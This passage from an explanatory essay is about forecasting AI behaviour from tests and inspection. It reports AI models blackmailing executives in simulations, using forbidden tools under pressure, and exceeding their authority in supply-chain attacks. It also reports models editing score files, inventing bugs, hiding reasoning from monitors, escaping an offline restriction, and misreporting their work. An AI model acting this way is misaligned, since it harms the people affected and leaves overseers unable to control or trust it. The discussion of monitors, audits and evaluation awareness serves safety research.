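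|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 × 1% = 0.999% | 0.001 × 40% = 0.04% | 1.04% |
| 5% | 0.95 × 1% = 0.95% | 0.05 × 40% = 2% | 2.95% |

When the rare context grows from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent of use, the overall incident rate nearly triples, although the weights have not changed. The rare context's share of incidents rises from about 4 per cent to about two-thirds, so a developer who had concentrated on ordinary use would now be working on the smaller part of the problem.

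Now suppose the developer knows both rates exactly, but thinks the rare context is equally likely to make up 0.1 or 5 per cent of next year's use. Her best forecast of the overall rate is about 2 per cent. Running the model another million times would not improve that forecast, so she would do better to study her customers. She could also change the overall rate by restricting the tools that produce the rare context.

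The share of use that occurs in a given context may also depend on how often the model misbehaves there. If the misbehaviour is useful to criminals, they will look for the context that produces it and use that context as often as they can. A context that is rare among ordinary customers can therefore be the usual one among people who want the model to misbehave. Treverton made a similar point about terrorists, who choose their methods after studying their target's defences.

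### How much does context matter?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one of the best-known demonstrations, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. VentureBeat reports that its researchers put 16 leading models from several companies into simulated businesses, where they could read company email and act on their own. When something threatened a model's goals or existence, models from every major provider sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an executive or leaking defence blueprints. The highest blackmail rate was 96 per cent. When the researchers left out the threats, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

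The researchers thought such consistency across companies pointed to a fundamental risk in agents of this kind, not a quirk of one firm's methods. But as Fortune (2025) reports, they also said they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real deployments usually offer gentler options. The 96 per cent is therefore the rate in one dangerous context, and the study could not establish how often that context arises in real use. If an office assistant met it once in a million tasks, it would add about one case of blackmail per million tasks.

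*PropensityBench* covers far more situations, with 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which means an AI system copying itself or gathering resources without permission. Sehwag and colleagues combined each scenario with six kinds of pressure, such as a tight deadline or a threat to replace the model, to make 5,874 tasks. In every task the model had a safe tool and a harmful one. Its instructions said that either would complete the job, but they forbade the harmful one and described the damage it would do. The tools were simulated, so a model didn't need any dangerous skill to choose the harmful one.

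The safe tool always returned an error, and the instructions said that the fault lay elsewhere in the system. The model could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it didn't use the forbidden tool, it received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. In separate runs, the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless name but left its function and the warnings unchanged. For example, they replaced a name that mentioned forcing "privilege escalation" with one that mentioned enabling "direct log access". For some of the 12 models, the table gives the share of tasks in which each model used the forbidden tool.

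| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure and a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure, but under pressure one used the forbidden tool in about an eighth of the tasks and the other in more than three-quarters. Measurements taken only without pressure could not have revealed this difference. Asking the models would not have revealed it either. When the researchers asked them whether the forbidden tools were allowed, more than 99 per cent of the answers were "no".

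But some of the rise under pressure may come from repetition. A run under pressure had up to 13 stages, including the calm first one, and counted as a failure if the model used the forbidden tool in any of them. If GPT-4o had a constant 4.7 per cent chance of using it at each stage, it would fail about 47 per cent of the time over 13 stages, almost exactly the observed rate. The same calculation gives 39 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, only half its actual rate, so pressure probably did affect that model. For Claude Sonnet 4 it gives 38 per cent, three times the actual rate, which suggests that the stages are not really independent and the calculation is only a rough check. Runs with 12 bland reminders in place of the urgent messages would separate the effect of repetition from that of pressure.

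The runs with harmless names are cleaner evidence, because they had the same number of stages and the same messages. Changing a name raised the average rate by 17 percentage points, and raised the rate of another model, o4-mini, from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent.

The results were also repeatable. The researchers ran the whole evaluation three times, and the standard deviation of a model's overall score was never more than 1.3 points. This supports the view that a rate in a fixed set of contexts is a fact that others can check. It does not show that each task ended the same way each time, because an average over thousands of tasks would be almost as steady if each outcome were a coin toss.

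### Predicting an untested context

Nobody can test an AI system in every context, but a tester may not need to if she knows which features of a situation affect its behavior and by how much. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to measure this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They built 11 settings in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They varied 12 features of each setting independently and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models.

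Six of the 12 features were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehaviour would serve one of the model's goals. They included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, and whether a human would review its actions. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, did not affect this. The features' listed values allow more than seven million combinations in a single setting, so even 600,000 samples could cover only a small fraction of them.

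The researchers filled the gap with a logistic regression, a formula in which each feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by a fixed amount. How much a feature changes the rate therefore depends on the starting rate. If three changes each double the odds, together they multiply the odds by eight, which raises a rate of 1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, but a rate of one in three to 80 per cent. A tester can use the formula, if it holds, to estimate the rate in a combination she has never tried, though the estimate may be badly wrong if two features together have an effect that neither has alone.

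Strategic and non-strategic features predicted behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict of goals, telling it not to act in ways humans would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently. Kent predicted foreign leaders by working out what a rational actor in their position would do. Applied to a model, that method captures some of the variation, but a forecaster also needs to know the wording of the instructions.

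Järviniemi and colleagues' first versions typically produced no misbehaviour, so they altered the settings until some appeared. For this reason, they compare rates between settings instead of offering any rate as typical. They also warn that adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves can mislead a researcher. She has picked a version that happened to work, and almost any change to it would probably reduce the rate. If she then removes a threat from the scenario and sees less misbehaviour, she may wrongly conclude that the model was protecting itself. To limit this problem, they tested their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

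### Two models in three settings

In September 2026 AISI reported on simulations with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the models were supposed to carry out a security test within set limits. Astra went beyond those limits and completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. The attacks were simulated, so no real system was harmed.

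Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. One evaluation tested whether a model would exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. It drew on an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the website of another company, Hugging Face. Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The security company Socket reports a third set of figures, from a simulation of ordinary tasks inside OpenAI, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

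| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an attack on outside software | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI: exceeded its authority on a hard or impossible task | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in simulated internal work | 73 | 34, in 54,218 tasks |

Which model is safer thus depends on the context and on what the tester counts. Socket notes that even in the simulated internal work, Astra had fewer flags overall but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI's claim that Astra is its "most aligned model" may hold in the situations OpenAI tested but not in AISI's.

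A rare context can also account for a large share of incidents. Astra's internal work produced about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. If we treat those flags and AISI's attacks as equally serious, which is only a rough comparison, a context like AISI's would account for half of all incidents once it made up about one task in 470.

AISI's figures may reflect capability as well as propensity, because they count only completed attacks. If Sol attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs but succeeded in only about a fifth of those attempts, its rate would be about 6 per cent even though it was as likely as Astra to attempt one. AISI did find that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often in general, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *PropensityBench* avoids this problem by making the harmful tool trivially easy to use.

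Several features of the context may have made Astra attack more often. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack. It often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

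AISI also tested Astra with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. Customers use a model with its safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before releasing Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A developer can therefore lower the rate of harm without changing the model's propensity. AISI considered its results limited mainly because Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently in response. Those signs are part of the context too, and a real target would not have them.

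### Do models have settled preferences?

If a model had a consistent set of preferences, an observer could learn them in one context and use them to predict its choices in others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argue in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that large models increasingly have such preferences. They listed 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would appear evenly split between the two outcomes.

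They then fitted a formula that gives each outcome an average value to the model, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If x has an average value of 1, y has 0 and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The better one such set of values accounts for all the answers, the more coherent the preferences are.

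The researchers also looked for cycles, like the one among the three Vardan ministers, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If each choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reach a much more sceptical conclusion. They gave five leading models survey questions about values, and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between the populations of different countries. They set the temperature to zero, so chance was unlikely to be the main cause.

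They also asked the models to compare job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Telling a model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed its ratings significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. Asking it to explain its reasoning before giving a rating also changed the results on three. But ratings on one dimension, attitudes to unequal power, barely moved under most of the changes.

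One experiment by Khan and colleagues challenges *Utility Engineering*, which had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when they forced it to lean one way or the other, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when they added a neutral option. They regard such preferences as "largely constructed responses" to the way the researcher asks.

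The two results are compatible. A diner may honestly say that he doesn't mind whether he has peas or beans, yet pick peas every time a waiter makes him choose. His choices are coherent, but they do not show that he cares much about peas. On the other hand, training may simply have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer when asked to rank human lives, and the forced choices might then reveal a leaning that this answer conceals. The *PropensityBench* models also gave the proper answer when asked about the rules and then broke them under pressure.

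The experiment with the neutral option also covered only one model and one of the many subjects in *Utility Engineering*, so it is weak evidence against coherence in general. Khan and colleagues allow that preferences may be stable in narrower circumstances. But their wider results show that a coherent ranking in one format may not carry over to another, and an agent rarely has to choose between two options labelled A and B. To predict an agent's behaviour, a forecaster would need to know which format, if either, resembles the situation in which the agent will act.

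Even a stable preference would not fully determine how an AI system acts. For forty years every president of Varda has wanted the valley, and none has taken it. Similarly, a model may consistently rank one outcome above another but never act on that ranking, because its instructions forbid it or because the opportunity never arises in its work.

### A version nobody has trained

Further training can change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained one model to reflect the views of a citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced its political bias, including in scenarios it was not trained on. The propensities of a developer's next version therefore depend partly on the developer's own plans. But the developer may not foresee all the effects of further training, because a change meant to fix one behaviour may affect another.

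AISI's figures show how quickly a forecast can go out of date. GPT-5.5 completed no unauthorised attacks, so a forecaster who relied on that result would have expected few from its successors. Sol then completed some and Astra many more. A forecaster who relied on OpenAI's test of authority, in which Astra did much better than Sol, might have expected the next version to be safer still. But according to Punto Informatico, OpenAI suspended the launch of that version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns that its protections might be insufficient.

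By December AISI had tested a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6. The results show capability, because AISI had told the models to break in. They do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more or less likely than its predecessor to attack something it has been told to leave alone.

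A model's capability may not help much in predicting its propensities. Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's rating for general ability and how often it used the forbidden tool under pressure. But they tested only 12 models, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction could easily have produced that figure. Järviniemi and colleagues, who tested 23 models, found that more capable ones tended to be more sensitive to conflicts of goals, but the models varied a good deal, and the researchers were less confident about such trends than about their results for individual models. If preferences become more coherent as models grow, later versions might be easier to predict from one context to another, but they could still have different preferences from earlier versions.

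### Models and leaders

A model's developer can restore the same weights and context and run the model again as often as her budget allows, whereas nobody can rerun a crisis between states. She can also change a single step. If Astra attacks after an automated reply tells it to use its best judgement, a tester can go back to that reply, replace it with a plain refusal and see what Astra does.

A president also remembers earlier questions, so if Lorne's diplomats ask him the same one ten times, by the tenth he knows what worries them and may answer accordingly. A model without a memory of earlier runs starts each one afresh, so a tester can repeat a question without the earlier answers affecting the later ones. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so a fault in one is present in all of them. Every copy has the same odds of misreading a badly worded order, whereas a thousand officials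 might each respond to it differently.

In other ways a leader is easier to predict because, as Bratman pointed out, people tend not to reconsider their intentions. Before a run begins, a model has generally made no decision about the task. It is like the president with two papers on his desk, who has not yet signed an order that a spy could steal. The model's weights give only the odds of each choice. During the run, an agent may write a plan in its notes and follow it for hours. That plan is part of the context, and an observer who reads it may learn what the agent is likely to do next, as Lorne's spy did when she copied the order for Friday.

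Outsiders may also be unable to rerun a model, since they may not have the weights and may lose access to the version they studied if the developer replaces it. Even those who can rerun the model cannot restore the rest of the world to its starting point. AISI could run Astra repeatedly, but it had to simulate the software developers whom Astra deceived. Real developers might have rejected the malicious code or reported the fake accounts on the first day, and Astra would then have faced a context that AISI had never tested.

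## Can testing or inspection reveal what an AI system will do?

A developer can test a model's behaviour, examine its internal calculations, or read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Testing is the most direct method and works well for common behaviour. AISI saw GPT-6 Astra attack outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, so a dozen runs would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Rare behaviour is much harder to find, because a model may be tested a few thousand times before release and used many millions of times afterwards.

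### Rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 uses. If p is that rate, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of runs | Chance of seeing it at least once | Average number of occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

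If an AI system causes an incident about once in 100,000 uses, a developer who stops testing after 1,000 runs has a 99 per cent chance of seeing none, yet her customers can expect about ten in the first million uses.

She can still use her clean result to put an upper limit on the rate. The limit is the rate at which 1,000 clean runs would be surprisingly lucky. If she counts anything with less than a 5 per cent chance as surprising, she finds the limit by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the rate and n is the number of runs. For small rates the answer is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. But a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 3,000 incidents in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, she would need 300,000 clean runs.

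The limit holds only for contexts like those she tested, because the calculation treats her runs as a random sample of the uses she cares about. Astra never exceeded its authority in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident, but a million more clean runs of that test would not have revealed what it did in AISI's test. Similarly, a thousand runs of ten scenarios can measure the rate in those scenarios quite precisely, but they provide only ten samples of the situations the model will meet.

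### Forecasting from near misses

A model that refuses a dangerous request 999,999 times in a million looks the same in most tests as one that always refuses. A tester who can measure the small chance that the model will comply learns more from each request. Jones, Tong and colleagues used such measurements in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to forecast failures that had not yet appeared. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with which the model is most likely to comply, and the more requests people make, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be.

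The researchers convert each request's probability of success, p, into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, the score tends to rise by the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the probabilities are written as powers of ten, this means that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion at each step. In the following invented example, it shrinks by a sixth.

| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one succeeds | As a power of ten |
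|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15,000 | 10⁻⁴·¹⁷ |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 3,000 | 10⁻³·⁴⁷ |

In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extended it.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of the work, they calculated the chance of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers and counting how often it appears. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the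 time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give developers false reassurance.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 would count as close even if the true rate were one in 100. But without the forecast, a developer who has seen no failures would have only the 3/n limit, which is the same for a model that nearly failed and one that never came close.

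Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They asked it multiple-choice questions while varying the instructions that told it what kind of assistant to be. Their forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the harmful option were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where the harmful option was never the more likely choice in the sample, the average error was 14 points, slightly better than the simpler method's 18. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

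All these forecasts assume that later requests resemble earlier ones. The researchers did not test what happens when the requests differ, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and customers find new uses for a model.

### Planted secrets

Lorne's perfect spy could read and understand every paper in the Vardan capital, but a developer who can read every number in a model doesn't know what most of them mean. To test how well inspectors can overcome this, researchers plant a secret in a model and ask others to find it.

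In a well-known 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and tested whether teams of auditors could discover it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiment worked. Developers often train a model using reward models, which are programs that score its answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model to believe that reward models had certain fixed biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, and to satisfy these biases while concealing that it was doing so. The exercise compared black-box access, which lets auditors only question a model, with white-box access, which also lets them examine its internal calculations. Because the researchers had planted the objective, they could tell whether an auditor's answer was right, just as the raiders who reached bin Laden's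 house could tell whether he was there.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or secretly favouring a particular country. The researchers trained half the models on sample conversations that displayed the behaviour and the other half on invented documents that described it. They trained all the models not to confess. An AI agent acted as the auditor and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

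The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its investigations when it could only talk to the target model. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having another model write many varied openings for the target to complete. Tools for examining a model's internal calculations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the easiest group of models, and made almost no difference on models trained with sample conversations. One tool, which adjusted the calculations to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

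Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up accurate hints and still not help the agent, because the agent rarely used the tool, could not separate the hints from noise, or did not work out what they implied. American agencies similarly failed to make use of the names of two future hijackers, which they had in 2000.

The agent also had an advantage over real auditors because it was instructed to look for a planted behaviour, while an auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. An agent that always makes ten guesses would wrongly report ten faults in a harmless model, so its success rate with planted behaviours doesn't show how far to trust its reports.

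### Reading a model's internal state

Gurnee and colleagues developed one of the most promising tools for inspection, the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes to the list affected the model's output at that point and later in the text, then averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. They can use these averages to translate a list of numbers into a ranking of words that the list makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, though the model may never write any of them.

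A test in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) shows that these words can help produce a model's answer. The researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

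The lens can reveal misconduct while it is happening. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model simply edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at the moment it changed course and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", slightly before its own text revealed the deception.

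A word on the lens is weaker evidence of what a model will do next. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's study of simulated businesses. As the model read about an executive's affair and his plan to shut it down, the lens showed "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival". Just before the model's turn to write, it showed "threatening", "assassination" and "murder". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, though an inspector might reasonably have predicted it from those words. A spy with only the first day's minutes of the Politburo's March 1979 meeting would have made the same mistake, because people can discuss an option at length before rejecting it.

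The lens also misses any concept that doesn't correspond to a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. Anthropic says the patterns the lens detects make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. A model can still write fluently and recall simple facts without these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised misbehaviour might be equally automatic, in which case the lens could miss it.

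They also tried it on models with planted faults. In the model that Marks and colleagues had built, "reward" and "bias" ranked among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a similar model without the planted objective. This is impressive, but the researchers already knew the objective and which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have had to notice two suspicious words among many ordinary ones.

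### Is a planted objective a fair test?

Planted objectives may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. The results from *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found it more than 80 per cent of the time in models trained on documents, but did much worse with models trained on sample conversations. Earlier work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite found that simple tools could recover the training material itself from some document-trained models. An auditor who succeeds this way may have discovered what the model was recently trained on, which is easier than discovering what it is inclined to do.

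Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues raises the same doubt. They examined a model at four stages of a process that taught it to cheat on programming tasks. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" once the model had read documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating itself. But these words became more common when it learned to cheat in real programming exercises, and less common after safety training, so the lens was probably picking up more than the documents. This model is also a fairer test than most, because its developers taught it about specific ways to cheat and it went on to misbehave in other ways that it hadn't been trained to.

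A planted objective is also artificial in that somebody wrote it down first, so the auditor is looking for a secret with a definite answer. A propensity that arises in training may have no such answer if it consists of many habits that together produce bad results in some contexts. The model would then have no "real objective" to find, just as the Vardan council had no settled intention before it voted.

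Planted objectives are better for exposing weak methods than for certifying good ones. A tool that cannot find a simple, deliberately planted objective is unlikely to find a vaguer one. There are probably exceptions, since a fault that arises naturally may be easy to spot if training has not taught the model to hide it.

### The reasoning a model writes down

Many models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can have another system check it for signs of trouble. The text is in ordinary language, so it is much easier to interpret than lists of numbers, and it may include a plan before the model carries it out.

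This source of evidence became less reliable in September 2026. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information and better able to control what it wrote. Forkast puts the scores for this kind of control at 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's more detailed report, which calls the decline "substantial".

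OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection. Astra could then deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes escaped notice in sabotage tasks too. The results therefore show mainly what Astra can do when asked, not that it tries to deceive monitors on its own. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

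Even so, weaker monitoring makes good results harder to interpret. In OpenAI's simulation of internal work, Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34. Suppose the monitoring system relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and caught 90 per cent of Sol's misconduct but only 60 per cent of Astra's. The true totals would be about 81 and 57, so Astra would still be better, but by a smaller margin. At Sol's assumed rate, Astra would be worse only if the system caught less than about 42 per cent of Astra's misconduct. These detection rates are invented, but a developer needs some estimate of the real ones before comparing two models by their flag counts.

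OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit a model without relying on its written reasoning. Astra uses a design called a looped transformer. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking this design further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

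Monitoring can also catch an act that nobody predicted. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Like the American warnings of late December 1979, the alert came after the operation had begun, but early enough to limit the damage.

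### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming, the covert pursuit of its own goals. In up to a third of the runs, the model's written reasoning discussed whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic later found that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recount both results in *EvalDetectBench* and note that they are minimum figures, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

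Li and colleagues measured more directly whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. Needham and colleagues had tested nine models in 2025 and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

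These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test in practice, because the researchers asked them directly. A model that can tell a test from real use when asked may never consider the question while working. Style also affected the answers. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings of real conversations.

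A model's ability to recognise tests matters if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it classifies a situation as a test, but misbehaves 7 per cent of the time when it classifies the situation as real. It recognises nine tests in ten and mistakes one real task in ten for a test. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 per cent of runs, while customers will see it misbehave in 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 per cent, nine times as often. Another 100,000 test runs would make the estimate of the 0.7 per cent rate more precise, but would not bring it closer to the rate customers see.

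Gurnee and colleagues found something like this in the blackmail scenario. The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was reading, and in 71 per cent of runs the model's written reasoning said that the scenario was a test. The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns for these and similar words. After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7 per cent. By the 3/n rule, the original 180 runs without blackmail had put the rate below about 1.7 per cent. That limit was correct for a model that recognised the test, but it did not apply once the researchers had suppressed that recognition.

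The edited model still refused in more than nine runs out of ten, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test explains only part of the unedited model's good behaviour. The 7 per cent figure also does not predict what would happen in real offices, because nobody uses the edited model.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is often small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not their reasoning said they were being tested. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. These results are compatible with the blackmail experiment, because most tests give a model little reason to misbehave, so recognising them would change its behaviour little, and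 a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. But they mean that a high score for recognising tests does not prove that a model behaves well only because it is being tested.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it can tell that a simulation has no real consequences. A tester who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether the measured rate of misbehaviour is too high or too low.

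One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. A tester removes the model's last reply and has the new model write another, so that most of the text is authentic. Li and colleagues found that the earlier replies still carried the style of the model that wrote them, which can distort measurements of how realistic the result looks. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Few intelligence agencies would have dared to withhold an estimate, but the decision was reasonable because the evidence was not enough to judge the model's alignment.

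### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the company did not publicly identify.

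Part of the trouble may have come from an improvement in the model's persistence. According to Mint, Jain said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. Persistence makes a model more useful, but it also creates more occasions for the model to continue when it should have asked permission. OpenAI had to balance persistence against restraint.

The company did not need to know how often the model would misbehave in real use. Suppose the old version had exceeded its authority in 20 of 1,000 tests, and the new version in 60 of the same tests. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap. If the same rates held in real use, the new version would cause 40,000 more violations per million tasks. Even if the tests exaggerated the difference tenfold, the new version would cause 4,000 more.

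Bad test results are also harder to dismiss than good ones. If recognising a test usually makes a model behave better, a model that fails anyway may do worse in real use. The model might instead have failed because it treated the tests as harmless simulations, but OpenAI would have needed evidence of that before relying on it. A delay was also easier to reverse than a release, because OpenAI could launch the model later if further work showed that its concerns were exaggerated, but could not undo what the model had already done for customers.
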